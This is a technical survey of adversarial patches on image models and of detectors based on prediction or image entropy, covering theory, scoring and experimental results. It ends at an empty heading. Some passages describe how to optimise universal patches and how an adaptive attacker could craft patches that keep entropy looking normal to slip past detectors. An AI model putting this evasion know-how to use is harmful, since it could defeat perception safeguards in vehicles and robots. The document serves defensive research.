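# Detecting and Removing Adversarial Patches with Prediction Entropy, and When the Detectors Can Be Evaded

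## Adversarial patches, entropy and how defences are scored

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital image or print it and stick it on a real object. Several defences look for the patch using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, then cover or repaint the suspected area and run the model again. Evidence about these defences comes from theory about a classifier's output, experiments that cover parts of images or measure the disorder of pixels, and attacks designed to evade the detectors. Separate work proves that no patch within stated limits can change the outcome on a given image, a property called certified robustness.

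In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the universal patch, a single pattern that works on many different images. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% probability. When they placed a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% probability.

To make such a sticker, the attacker starts from some pattern $p$, pastes it onto a random training photograph $x$ at a random location $l$ with a random rotation and scale $t$, and computes how the pixels of $p$ should change to make the target label $\hat{y}$ more probable. Many repetitions approximate

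$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right],$$

where $A$ is the operation that pastes the transformed patch into the photograph. The average runs over backgrounds and positions, so the finished patch cannot depend on any one of them, and the attacker need not know the scene in advance. Brown and colleagues suspect that the trick works because a classifier has to pick one label for a picture with several things in it, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

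VGG16 is long out of date, but newer models share the weakness. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, attacked π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its success rate on a set of simulated tasks fell from 54.4% to 26.0% when a patch appeared in the camera view ten times during each attempt.

### What the attacker may change

Most research on fooling image models concerns faint perturbations of the whole picture rather than patches. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual rule that the altered image must lie within a small distance ε of the original. In the most common version, the attacker may change every pixel by at most ε, and a person typically doesn't notice the difference.

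A patch attacker works under nearly the opposite rule. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the patched image as

$$r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot x',$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is any image the attacker likes, and $r$ is a grid of ones with zeros inside the patch region. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Outside the region nothing changes. Inside it the attacker has complete control, and there is no ε.

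The region can be anywhere in the image, and the defender does not know where. A square of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image, a common input size for classifiers, and can be placed in 30,625 positions. Checking each position separately would mean running the classifier 30,625 times per image.

Attackers can also benefit from choosing where to place a patch. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches over a dense grid of positions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They scored each patch by its attack success rate, which here means the share of images that the classifier labels correctly without the patch and wrongly with it. One 50-by-50 patch fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random, but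 for 84% of images at least one position worked. A defence tested only on patches in a fixed corner has therefore been tested against a fairly weak attack.

### Prediction entropy and image entropy

A classifier's output is a list of class probabilities, one number for each label, which add up to 1. The label with the largest number is the prediction. Entropy condenses the whole list into a single figure. The measure goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and for probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

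$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

in units called bits. A label with probability zero adds nothing to the sum.

With two classes, an even split of (0.5, 0.5) gives the maximum entropy, 1.00 bit. Probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) give 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or 0.29 bits, and (0.99, 0.01) give 0.08 bits. With $K$ classes the maximum is $\log_2 K$, which is just under 10 bits for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some papers use the natural logarithm, which multiplies every value by 0.69, so a threshold from one paper may not apply to another.

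Prediction entropy is the entropy of a model's class probabilities. It is high when the probabilities are spread over many labels and low when one label takes nearly everything, whether or not that label is right. For the banana photograph, a probability of 97% for "banana" implies an entropy between 0.19 and 0.49 bits, depending on how the remaining 3% divides among the other 999 classes. The 99% for "toaster" implies between 0.08 and 0.18 bits. The fooled prediction therefore had the lower entropy, and a detector that flagged only high values would have missed it.

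Image entropy applies the same formula to pixel values, without a classifier. For a small window of the picture, $p_i$ is the share of pixels that have the value $i$. A window of plain blue sky has an entropy near zero. A window half black and half white has 1 bit, and one in which all 256 grey levels are equally common has 8 bits, the maximum for an ordinary greyscale image. The formula ignores how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth ramp through all the greys scores as high as random speckle of the same greys.

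Prediction entropy and image entropy are easy to mix up, because the best-known "entropy-based" patch defence uses image entropy. That defence, *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023), looks for patches by measuring the entropy of the pixels in a sliding window. Some papers make the distinction clear, but others do not. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) defines entropy-based defences as those that compute the entropy of pixels. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bases its own detector on prediction entropy and lists Jedi among earlier entropy methods without mentioning that Jedi uses image entropy.

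The phrase "entropy map" is ambiguous. It can mean a map of image entropy, made by sliding a window over the pixels, or a map of prediction entropy, made by sliding a covering block over the image and rerunning the classifier at each position. In another variant, *STRAP-ViT* (2026) measures entropy inside a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into tiles and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It reports higher entropy in the tokens that overlap a patch.

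Results for one kind of entropy do not carry over to another. A photograph of dense foliage can have high image entropy while the classifier assigns 99% probability to "tree", and a gaudy patch can have high image entropy while making the classifier very confident in a wrong answer.

### Detection, localisation and recovery

A complete defence has three stages. Detection determines whether the image contains a patch. Localisation marks the patch's pixels, usually as a mask. Recovery covers those pixels with a uniform colour, or fills them with content inferred from the surroundings (inpainting), then runs the classifier again to try to recover the correct label.

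Many defences leave out a stage. Jedi, for example, has no separate detection stage and sends every image through localisation and repair. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) object to this design in *Saliuitl* because most images in practice are clean, so constant repair wastes computation and can spoil correct predictions. In the robot experiments, Horiba and colleagues' repair suppresses a patch-related signal inside the model and leaves the pixels unchanged. With no attack, leaving this repair on permanently cut π0.5's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%. When a detector switched it on only after an alarm, the rate was 54.6%.

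A defence that stops after detecting a patch also has a drawback. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can trigger the alarm every time and force the system to withhold an answer, which doesn't help a car without a human driver.

### The scores

For detection, the true positive rate is the share of patched images that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that do. Both are needed to judge a detector, and plain accuracy can hide them. If half the test images carry a patch, a detector that catches a fifth of the patches with no false alarms is 60% accurate, the same as one that catches every patch but flags four in five clean images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) gives a similar warning and recommends reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high in use. If one image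 in 10,000 has a patch, that rate produces about a hundred false alarms for each patched image.

The standard score for localisation is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted mask and the real patch, divided by the area they cover together. A perfect mask scores 1. A 50-by-50 mask that sits ten pixels to one side of a 50-by-50 patch scores 2,000/3,000, or 0.67. Tarchoun and colleagues count a patch as detected when the IoU is above 0.5, so their "patch detection rate" measures localisation.

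A good IoU does not guarantee a good defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences for object detectors, which are models that draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture. NAPGuard, a defence that uses a trained patch finder, had the best overlap. NutNet, which looks for regions that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly, had only average overlap, yet attacks had the lowest success rate against it. Part of the reason may be that IoU falls when a mask covers background as well as when it misses part of the patch. A 70-by-70 mask that completely covers a 50-by-50 patch has an IoU of 0.51, and a mask that covers exactly half the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.50. The large mask removes the whole patch along with some background, while the small one leaves 1,250 patch pixels in place.

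To see how recovery is scored, suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and a patch makes it fail on 500 of those 800. A defence restores the correct label on 350 of the 500, a recovery rate of 70%. Of the 300 images the classifier still labelled correctly with the patch, the defence causes errors on 15, or 5%. The robust accuracy, which is the share of attacked images labelled correctly with the defence in place, is (350 + 285)/1,000 = 63.5%, assuming the 200 images mislabelled without the patch remain mislabelled.

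Tarchoun and colleagues call that 5% the lost prediction rate. Byrd Victorica and colleagues call the same quantity the inflicted attack rate. They use "lost prediction rate" for damage to clean images, measured on the unpatched originals of the images where the attack works, so the term can mean different things in different papers. Object detectors are scored by average precision instead of accuracy. Average precision combines how many of the objects the model finds with how many of its boxes are correct.

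### White-box and adaptive attackers

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Such an attacker may still know nothing about the defence. *RAID* (2020), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, separates static white-box attackers, who are unaware of the detector, from adaptive ones, who know about it and can shape the attack to get past it. For their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues used patches trained with full access to the object detectors but without regard to the defences. They tested adaptive attacks separately and found that these can substantially bypass existing defences.

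*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack more strictly. The attacker builds it after the defence is completely specified, uses everything known about the defence, and is limited only by the threat model. If a detector measures prediction entropy, the attacker could train the patch to produce both the wrong label and a normal-looking entropy. If it measures image entropy instead, the attacker could restrict the patch to a few colours.

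Even if real attackers seldom know so much, Carlini and colleagues argue from an old principle in cryptography that a designer should assume the method is public and keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Those defences were meant for manipulated inputs in general, not patches specifically, but the same logic applies. An attacker who knows the defence can still use an ordinary patch, so robust accuracy measured with ordinary patches is at best an upper limit on robust accuracy against someone trying to beat the defence.

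## Theory: why a patch can raise or lower prediction entropy

The designer of a patch detector based on prediction entropy must decide whether to flag unusually high values, unusually low values or both, and theory doesn't settle the choice. Entropy may rise because an attacked image is unlike the training data, which should spread out the class probabilities. It may instead fall because attacks work by concentrating probability on one label. Researchers developed most such arguments for faint perturbations of the whole image, and not all of them apply to patches.

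### The case for high entropy

Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels, most of which look like static. Researchers often picture these photographs as lying on a thin surface, called the data manifold, in a space with one dimension per pixel value. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that an attack which changes the label without changing what a person sees must push the image off the manifold. The model had no training data there, so its output should be uncertain. Patches fit this assumption fairly well because ordinary photo collections contain few patterns like the optimised, coloured blobs in a patch.

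Feinman and colleagues also describe attacked images that would be hard to catch. A measure of uncertainty may reveal an image near the boundary between two labels, and a measure of distance may reveal one far from the training images of the wrong label. Neither measure works well when the image lies in a pocket close to those training images and well away from the boundary.

Distance from the training data does not by itself explain why probabilities should spread out. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, propose a mechanism. The last layer of a classifier compares a list of features $z$, computed from the image, with a list of weights $w_i$ for each class. The score for class $i$ is

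$$w_i \cdot z = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two lists. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of the features that distinguish the training classes, so $\lVert z \rVert$ is small, and it tends to combine them in unusual ways, so no angle is small either. The scores end up close together. With three classes, scores of 10, 0 and 0 give the top label 99.99% and an entropy of about 0.001 bits. Features a tenth as strong give scores of 1, 0 and 0, a top probability of 58% and an entropy of 1.41 bits.

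Pearce and colleagues tested how well entropy separates images like those a network was trained on from images in unrelated datasets. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average AUC was 0.884 for networks trained from scratch, and 0.995 in other tests with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

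They caution that these results don't cover adversarial examples, and another of their experiments suggests why a patch may behave differently. They trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then ran it on about 100 million random grids. The grids with the most confident predictions were noisy, but all contained features that resembled digits. Random images seldom have such strong features, but a patch attacker uses gradients to search for them. If Brown and colleagues are right that a patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object, it should produce strong features and a confident output.

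A separate argument for high entropy comes from the decision boundary, where the two leading labels have equal probability. Neither can exceed 50%, so the entropy is at least 1 bit. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *USAD* that attacked images often lie near such boundaries, because small perturbations carry them across. This reasoning is weaker for patches. A small ε may stop an attacker from moving an image far past the boundary, but ε does not apply inside a patch, so the attacker can move the image further. Zhou and colleagues also allow for changes in either direction. Part of their test compares how widely a network's internal features scatter for suspect and clean images, because an attack may make them more or less dispersed.

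### Confident predictions far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a network's predictions need not become more uncertain as inputs move away from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

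For almost any input $x$, as a multiplier $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, where each score is a fixed slope times $\alpha$ plus a constant. Unless classes have identical slopes there, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, so the top probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0.

The outcome depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from those examples. The ReLU theorem does not directly predict what a patch will do, because the fixed range of pixel values limits how far an image can be scaled. Pearce and colleagues add that brightening an image enormously is an unrealistic way to make it unfamiliar. Still, the theorem shows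 that a network's output need not be uncertain where it lacks training data.

### Why an attack can lower entropy

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, start from the manifold hypothesis and agree that entropy should rise far from natural images. But they argue that an attack also pushes entropy down as a side effect, because it either raises the probability of a target label or lowers the probability of the current one, and the probabilities sum to one.

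The argument that a patch lowers prediction entropy is convincing for targeted patches. Brown and colleagues maximised the log probability of the target label, which is highest when that label has probability 1. Every other label then has probability 0 and the entropy is 0, so the attacker lowers the entropy without having to know that anyone measures it.

A patch can raise entropy if it only partly shifts the prediction to its target label. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 97% "banana" and 3% "toaster", for an entropy of 0.19 bits. As a toaster patch gets stronger, entropy rises to 1 bit at an even split between the two labels, then falls to 0.19 bits at 97% "toaster" and 0.08 bits at 99%. A patch that is too small, badly lit or partly hidden may leave the prediction somewhere in the middle.

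The training objective also gives the attacker little reward for raising the target's probability once it is already high. On a single photograph, going from 1% to 10% adds as much to the log probability as going from 10% to 100%, while going from 90% to 99% adds only about 4% as much. A universal patch has to work on many scenes, so it could leave some of them with only moderate confidence.

Smith and Gal also apply their argument to untargeted attacks, where it has a gap. The attacker lowers the probability of the correct label, but the sum-to-one rule does not determine how the lost probability is distributed among the other labels. Entropy is low if one of them receives nearly all the probability, but 9.96 bits if it is spread equally over the 999 other labels in ImageNet.

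### Disagreement among versions of a model

Prediction entropy can be high because the picture is ambiguous or because the model has too little relevant data. To separate these causes, researchers run several versions of the model on the same image. Smith and Gal get their versions from dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run. If $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities from version $t$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $T$ versions, then

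$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) + I .$$

The left side is the prediction entropy of the averaged output. The sum on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the versions' separate entropies. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information, which comes from disagreement among the versions.

Suppose there are two versions and two classes. If both versions give (0.5, 0.5), the prediction entropy and the expected entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one version gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), so the prediction entropy is still 1 bit. But the expected entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits are mutual information.

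Expected entropy is usually interpreted as ambiguity in the data, and mutual information as the model's lack of knowledge. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) reviews criticisms of this standard measure, including that expected entropy can be higher or lower than the true ambiguity, depending on which versions of the model go into the average. The equation itself still holds.

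Mutual information can also be written as

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{y} p_t(y)\log_2\frac{p_t(y)}{\bar{p}(y)} ,$$

the average divergence of each version from the mean, which is never negative. Expected entropy is never negative either, so

$$0 \le I \le H(\bar{p}) .$$

A patch that makes the averaged output confident therefore lowers both measures. Fooling a single version is not enough, because if the other versions disagree, the average spreads out and mutual information can be high.

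The two measures can move in opposite directions even though the inequality holds. Suppose twenty versions all give a clean photograph 60% "dog" and 40% "cat". The prediction entropy is 0.97 bits and the mutual information is zero. After an attack, nineteen versions give 100% "dog" and one gives 100% "cat". The prediction entropy falls to 0.29 bits, while the mutual information rises to 0.29 bits.

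Smith and Gal saw a similar split when they attacked a cat-and-dog classifier with faint changes to the whole image. For one attack, using high prediction entropy to detect attacked images gave an AUC of 0.07, far worse than guessing, because those images mostly had lower entropy than clean ones. Using mutual information gave an AUC of 0.73.

Mutual information also has an advantage on ambiguous clean images. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high prediction entropy, so a detector that flags high entropy would raise a false alarm. Smith and Gal compared realistic in-between digits with images made by blending the pixels of two digits. Prediction entropy was high for both, but mutual information rose clearly only for the pixel blends, which do not resemble the training data.

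However, dropout is a crude way to obtain different versions of a network. Smith and Gal found "holes" in its uncertainty estimates, where a meaningless scribble got a confident label. Combining several separately trained dropout networks closed some of these holes.

### How confidence caps entropy

The top probability alone puts a limit on prediction entropy. Let $p$ be the top probability among $K$ classes, and let $q_i = p_i/(1-p)$ be each other label's share of the remainder. Putting $p_i = (1-p)q_i$ into the entropy formula splits it into two parts:

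$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H(q), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) .$$

Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The list $q$ covers $K-1$ labels, so its entropy is at most $\log_2(K-1)$. Hence

$$H \le h(p) + (1-p)\log_2(K-1) .$$

Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, give the same cap and show that entropy reaches it when the remaining labels are equally likely. The cap is closely related to Fano's inequality, a standard result that links entropy to the probability of error. They also show that when $p$ is at least one half, entropy cannot be lower than $h(p)$, the value it takes when one other label has all the remaining probability.

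For $p = 0.99$ and $K = 1000$, $h(p)$ is 0.081 bits and $(1-p)\log_2(K-1)$ is 0.01 × 9.964, or 0.100 bits. The entropy can therefore be at most about 0.18 bits, less than 2% of the 9.97-bit maximum for 1000 classes.

| Top probability (1,000 classes) | Lowest possible entropy, bits | Highest possible entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
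| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The cap on entropy keeps falling as $p$ rises. A detector that flags only entropies above 0.2 bits will therefore miss every patch that causes the model to give the target class a probability of at least 99%, regardless of the image. Switching to mutual information with the same threshold would not help if the averaged output is that confident, because mutual information cannot exceed prediction entropy.

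### What to expect from real patches

A weak patch may raise entropy by leaving the output near a decision boundary, and an untargeted patch may raise it by spreading probability over many labels. A strong targeted patch may lower it. A detector therefore needs to flag both high and low values to catch both uncertain and confident errors.

Whether a patch raises or lowers entropy also depends on the scene. A patch that gives its target class 90% probability leaves the prediction with an entropy between 0.47 and 1.47 bits. The same patch would lower the entropy of a cluttered scene that started at 3 bits and raise that of a clear photograph that started at 0.1 bits. The detector has no clean copy of the scene, so it can only test whether the entropy is unusual for a clean image.

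Flagging both very low and very high entropy works only if most clean images fall in between. A clean photograph with 99% for the correct label can have the same entropy as a patched one with 99% for the wrong label. If many clean predictions are that confident, a low-entropy alarm will often flag clean images. A patch can also change a prediction from 97% "banana" to 97% "toaster" without changing the entropy, and an attacker who knows the detector could aim for that.

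Recent studies have found effects in both directions. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that a faint whole-image attack tended to raise the top probability, so low confidence detected the attack worse than chance (AUC 0.37). *AEGIS* (2026) reports higher entropy on attacked images, including patched ones, for a classifier designed to lower its confidence when there is little evidence for any class. The theory describes which outputs are possible, but how often real patches produce each one has to be measured.

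## Measurements of uncertainty in a single prediction

The way to look for a patch that takes the least computation is to examine the probabilities the model already produces for the unaltered image. Researchers have tried this with models that label every pixel, with object detectors and with ordinary classifiers, though some of their measures need several versions of the model. Most of the attacks they tested were faint whole-image perturbations, so the results for patches rest on much less evidence than the overall scores suggest.

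### Uncertainty across a street scene

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image, so each pixel has its own class probabilities and prediction entropy. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) built a detector from these probabilities.

Let $p_1$ be the highest class probability at a pixel and $p_2$ the second highest. Besides the entropy, the detector uses the variation ratio $V$ and the probability margin $M$:

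$$V = 1 - p_1, \qquad M = 1 - p_1 + p_2 .$$

All three measures rise with uncertainty. A pixel with probabilities of 0.6 for road, 0.3 for pavement and 0.1 for car has an entropy of 1.30 bits, a variation ratio of 0.4 and a margin of 0.7. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the values fall to 0.16 bits, 0.02 and 0.03.

The detector averages each measure over the whole image and also records the average probability of each class. This reduces an image to $C + 3$ numbers, where $C$ is the number of classes. Cityscapes, a collection of German street photographs, is usually scored on 19 classes, which gives 22 numbers per image.

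The class averages may help because predictions for some classes are uncertain even in clean images. The attack in *OmniPatch* (2026) computes the average entropy of each class in Cityscapes and treats the most uncertain class as the best place for a patch. A street scene with a lot of that class would have a high average entropy even without an attack.

Maag and Fischer tried four ways of using these measurements to decide whether an image had been attacked. The simplest puts a threshold on mean entropy alone. Two others, a one-class support vector machine and a fitted ellipse, learn the normal range from clean images, so they can flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. The last, logistic regression, learns from both clean and attacked images. The attacked images used for training all came from one weak attack, and the method was then tested on other attacks. All four methods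 depend on the attacker not targeting the detector.

The tests used validation images from Cityscapes and from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Most of the attacks were versions of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error. An iterative version, I-FGSM, takes up to 20 smaller steps. Other attacks erased one class from the segmentation or replaced the whole segmentation with that of an unrelated scene.

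For targeted attacks, detection accuracy exceeded 80% on every model. Logistic regression reached 96.89% against an attack that hid pedestrians from the segmentation model DeepLabv3+, even though only about 15% of the pixels had wrong labels. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the accuracy at the best of 40 thresholds, whereas a defender would have to choose the threshold before knowing the attack.

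Maag and Fischer also measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%. At that false positive rate, a car that checks ten frames per second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

### A strong attack that lowered entropy

The detectors performed worse on untargeted I-FGSM, although it was one of the stronger attacks. On Pascal VOC, its strongest setting caused 81% of pixels to be mislabeled, compared with 17% for the one-step version. The segmentations of attacked images contained only a few classes, spread over large areas with low uncertainty. Entropy remained high only along the borders between these areas, so the average entropy fell below that of the clean image.

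Maag and Fischer note that the downward shift could itself reveal the attack, provided the detector also flags low values.

Targeted I-FGSM had the opposite effect and produced the highest uncertainty of all. Its target at each pixel was the class with the lowest predicted probability, which is about the hardest one to reach. An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class, including one that is easy to reach. Raising the probability of a target label should eventually lower entropy, but the segmentations were broken into many small pieces, which suggests that the targeted attack often stopped partway.

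Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the work on Cityscapes with five segmentation models and more recent attacks. Detection accuracy at the best threshold averaged 89.36% across the attacks and models. For DeepLabv3+, AUCs were between 0.80 and 1.00 for attacks that erased cars or pedestrians. Untargeted I-FGSM was again hard to detect.

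Attacks that made the model predict a different street scene were harder to detect when the model was confident in the false labels. ALMA prox and DAG reproduced the false scene rather well but left some areas very uncertain. PGD and SSMM produced large areas of confident labels, and the detectors caught them less often.

Maag and colleagues also fed the full map of prediction entropy into a small neural network instead of averaging it. Classifiers trained on attacked images, whether they used the map or the averages, often had the best scores. On one model, DDRNet, they did worse than the detectors trained only on clean images, so training on one attack had helped them little in detecting the others. Detection was also weaker on the two transformer models, which were harder to fool.

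None of the attacks in the 2024 study was a patch, so the 89.36% figure does not directly measure how often this method would find one.

### Patches in the segmentation test

In their 2023 study, Maag and Fischer attacked two segmentation models, DDRNet and BiSeNet, with patches designed to work across changes of angle and viewpoint. The share of pixels mislabelled was 36 percentage points higher on BiSeNet than on DDRNet. Detection was much worse on DDRNet, even though uncertainty rose across the image, especially along the edges of the patch.

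Maag and Fischer attribute the gap to the strength of the attack. This is plausible, since a patch that changes few labels also changes few probabilities. Averaging makes the problem worse, because a patch that raises entropy by 1 bit over 2% of the pixels and has no effect elsewhere raises the image's average by only 0.02 bits.

The detector's training may also have contributed. For the patch test, Maag and Fischer trained the logistic regression on outputs from DeepLabv3+ when testing on DDRNet, and on outputs from HRNet when testing on BiSeNet. The paired models had similar accuracy, but equally accurate models can still differ in how confident they usually are. The test thus introduced a new attack and a new model at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

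### Printed patches in real scenes

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) studied patches under much less controlled conditions. They printed 60 patches, each designed to make an object detector report something that wasn't there, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches in public places with their phones, producing 1,011 pictures. A typical patch filled about 2% of the image.

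Printing and photographing the patches weakened them considerably. The patches caused false detections in 65% to 77% of cases, depending on the object detector, when Braunegg and colleagues pasted them digitally into photographs, but in 17% to 38% of cases in real scenes. The detector reported the intended object in only 2% to 11% of the photographs. More often it reported something else, commonly a kite, perhaps because kites have similarly bright colours.

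Braunegg and colleagues defined a fooling event as a detection that overlaps the patch. They counted only detections with a confidence above 0.30 and excluded boxes more than twice the size of the patch, because these probably belonged to a real object behind the patch. Fooling events and other detections had similar confidence, so a confidence threshold alone would not have separated them well.

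They then tried measuring disagreement between repeated predictions. For each detected box, they ran the last part of the object detector repeatedly, with dropout on half the units in one layer, and used the variance of the class predictions as the detection's uncertainty. They applied dropout only after the detector had chosen its candidate boxes, because otherwise the boxes would have changed from run to run. This also kept the amount of computation low, since most of the network had to run only once.

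The test covered 4,428 detections, of which 273 were fooling events. Braunegg and colleagues plotted the results as receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which show how the true positive rate changes with the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Uncertainty separated fooling events from other detections effectively, and so did a second score that measured how closely the network's internal features resembled those of normal detections of the same class. Combining the two was only marginally better than using uncertainty alone.

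Fooling events made up only 6.2% of the detections, which ROC curves do not show. A threshold that caught 80% of them at a false positive rate of 10% would flag 218 fooling events and about 416 other detections, so roughly two in three alarms would be false.

Braunegg and colleagues suggest that uncertainty worked well because many fooling events lie near decision boundaries. The patches rarely produced their intended labels, which fits this explanation. For example, if the detector reports a kite when the patch was meant to look like a suitcase, the patch has moved the prediction away from "nothing here" but not to the target. However, they did not measure the distance to a boundary.

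The choice of object detector may have made the patches easier to catch. Braunegg and colleagues optimised the patches against three detectors but measured uncertainty on a fourth. An attacker with access to the fourth might have pushed its predictions further past the boundary, where the versions produced by dropout would be more likely to agree.

The experiment also doesn't clearly separate the effect of patches from that of ordinary mistakes. Every fooling event was an error, while many of the other detections were correct, so high uncertainty could be a sign of errors in general rather than of patches specifically. Braunegg and colleagues acknowledge that false detections without a patch and unusual examples of real objects complicate the result. Photographs of equally colourful printed sheets with no adversarial design would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

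The method needs a false detection to examine. If a patch hides a person from the object detector, the method may have no box whose uncertainty it can measure.

### Confident errors on small images

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that patches and faint perturbations can affect entropy differently. On clean images, low prediction entropy usually means that a classifier is right. But Ma and colleagues found that under whole-image attacks, the error rate stayed high even among images with very low entropy, and stronger attacks tended to produce lower entropy.

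Some attacks did not fit the pattern. DeepFool, for example, searches for a small change that just crosses a decision boundary, which leaves the two leading labels nearly tied. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, DeepFool's images overlapped with clean images in entropy and were hard to detect.

Ma and colleagues then tested patches covering half the image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the classifier ResNet18. The patches caused many errors, but the errors were not concentrated at low entropy. Ma and colleagues think this is because each patch had to work on many images, while each whole-image attack was tailored to one.

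That explanation agrees with the theoretical point that a universal patch may produce only moderate confidence on some scenes. But the attacks differ in more than universality, since the whole-image attacks could alter every pixel slightly, while the patches could alter half the pixels freely. Testing a patch optimised separately for each image would show whether universality or the shape of the attack makes the difference.

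It is also unclear how far the result extends to smaller patches. Covering half of a photograph hides much of the object, and a plain grey block of that size might also make the prediction uncertain, but the study does not include that comparison. With a patch that covers 5% of the image, the object usually stays visible, so the image contains evidence for both the true label and the false one.

Smaller patches were also much less effective in this setting. ResNet18 labelled about 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the table gives its accuracy with patches of different sizes and no defence.

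| Share of the CIFAR-10 image covered | Accuracy with no defence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 20% | 43.4% |
| 30% | 36.5% |
| 40% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 17.6% |

Ma and colleagues examined entropy only at 50%. At 10%, many predictions may be split between the true label and a wrong one. There would again be few confident errors, but the cause would be a weak patch rather than a hidden object.

The share of an image that an attacker controls is a poor guide to how many pixels they can change when images differ in size. Half of a 32-by-32 CIFAR image is 512 pixels, while a 50-by-50 patch on a 224-by-224 photograph has 2,500 pixels but covers 5% of the image. Small patches on larger images can produce confident errors, as the toaster sticker shows. The CIFAR result is good evidence that not all attacks lower entropy, but it doesn't show what a small patch does on a full-sized photograph.

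Ma and colleagues' detector accepts an image as clean if its entropy and a second score are both below thresholds set from clean images. The second score measures, for example, whether the classifier gives the same answer after the image is rotated. The entropy check flags only high entropy, although the confident errors that motivated the method have low entropy, so only the second score can catch them. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82.6% to 88.4% across seven whole-image attacks.

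### Choosing the wrong direction

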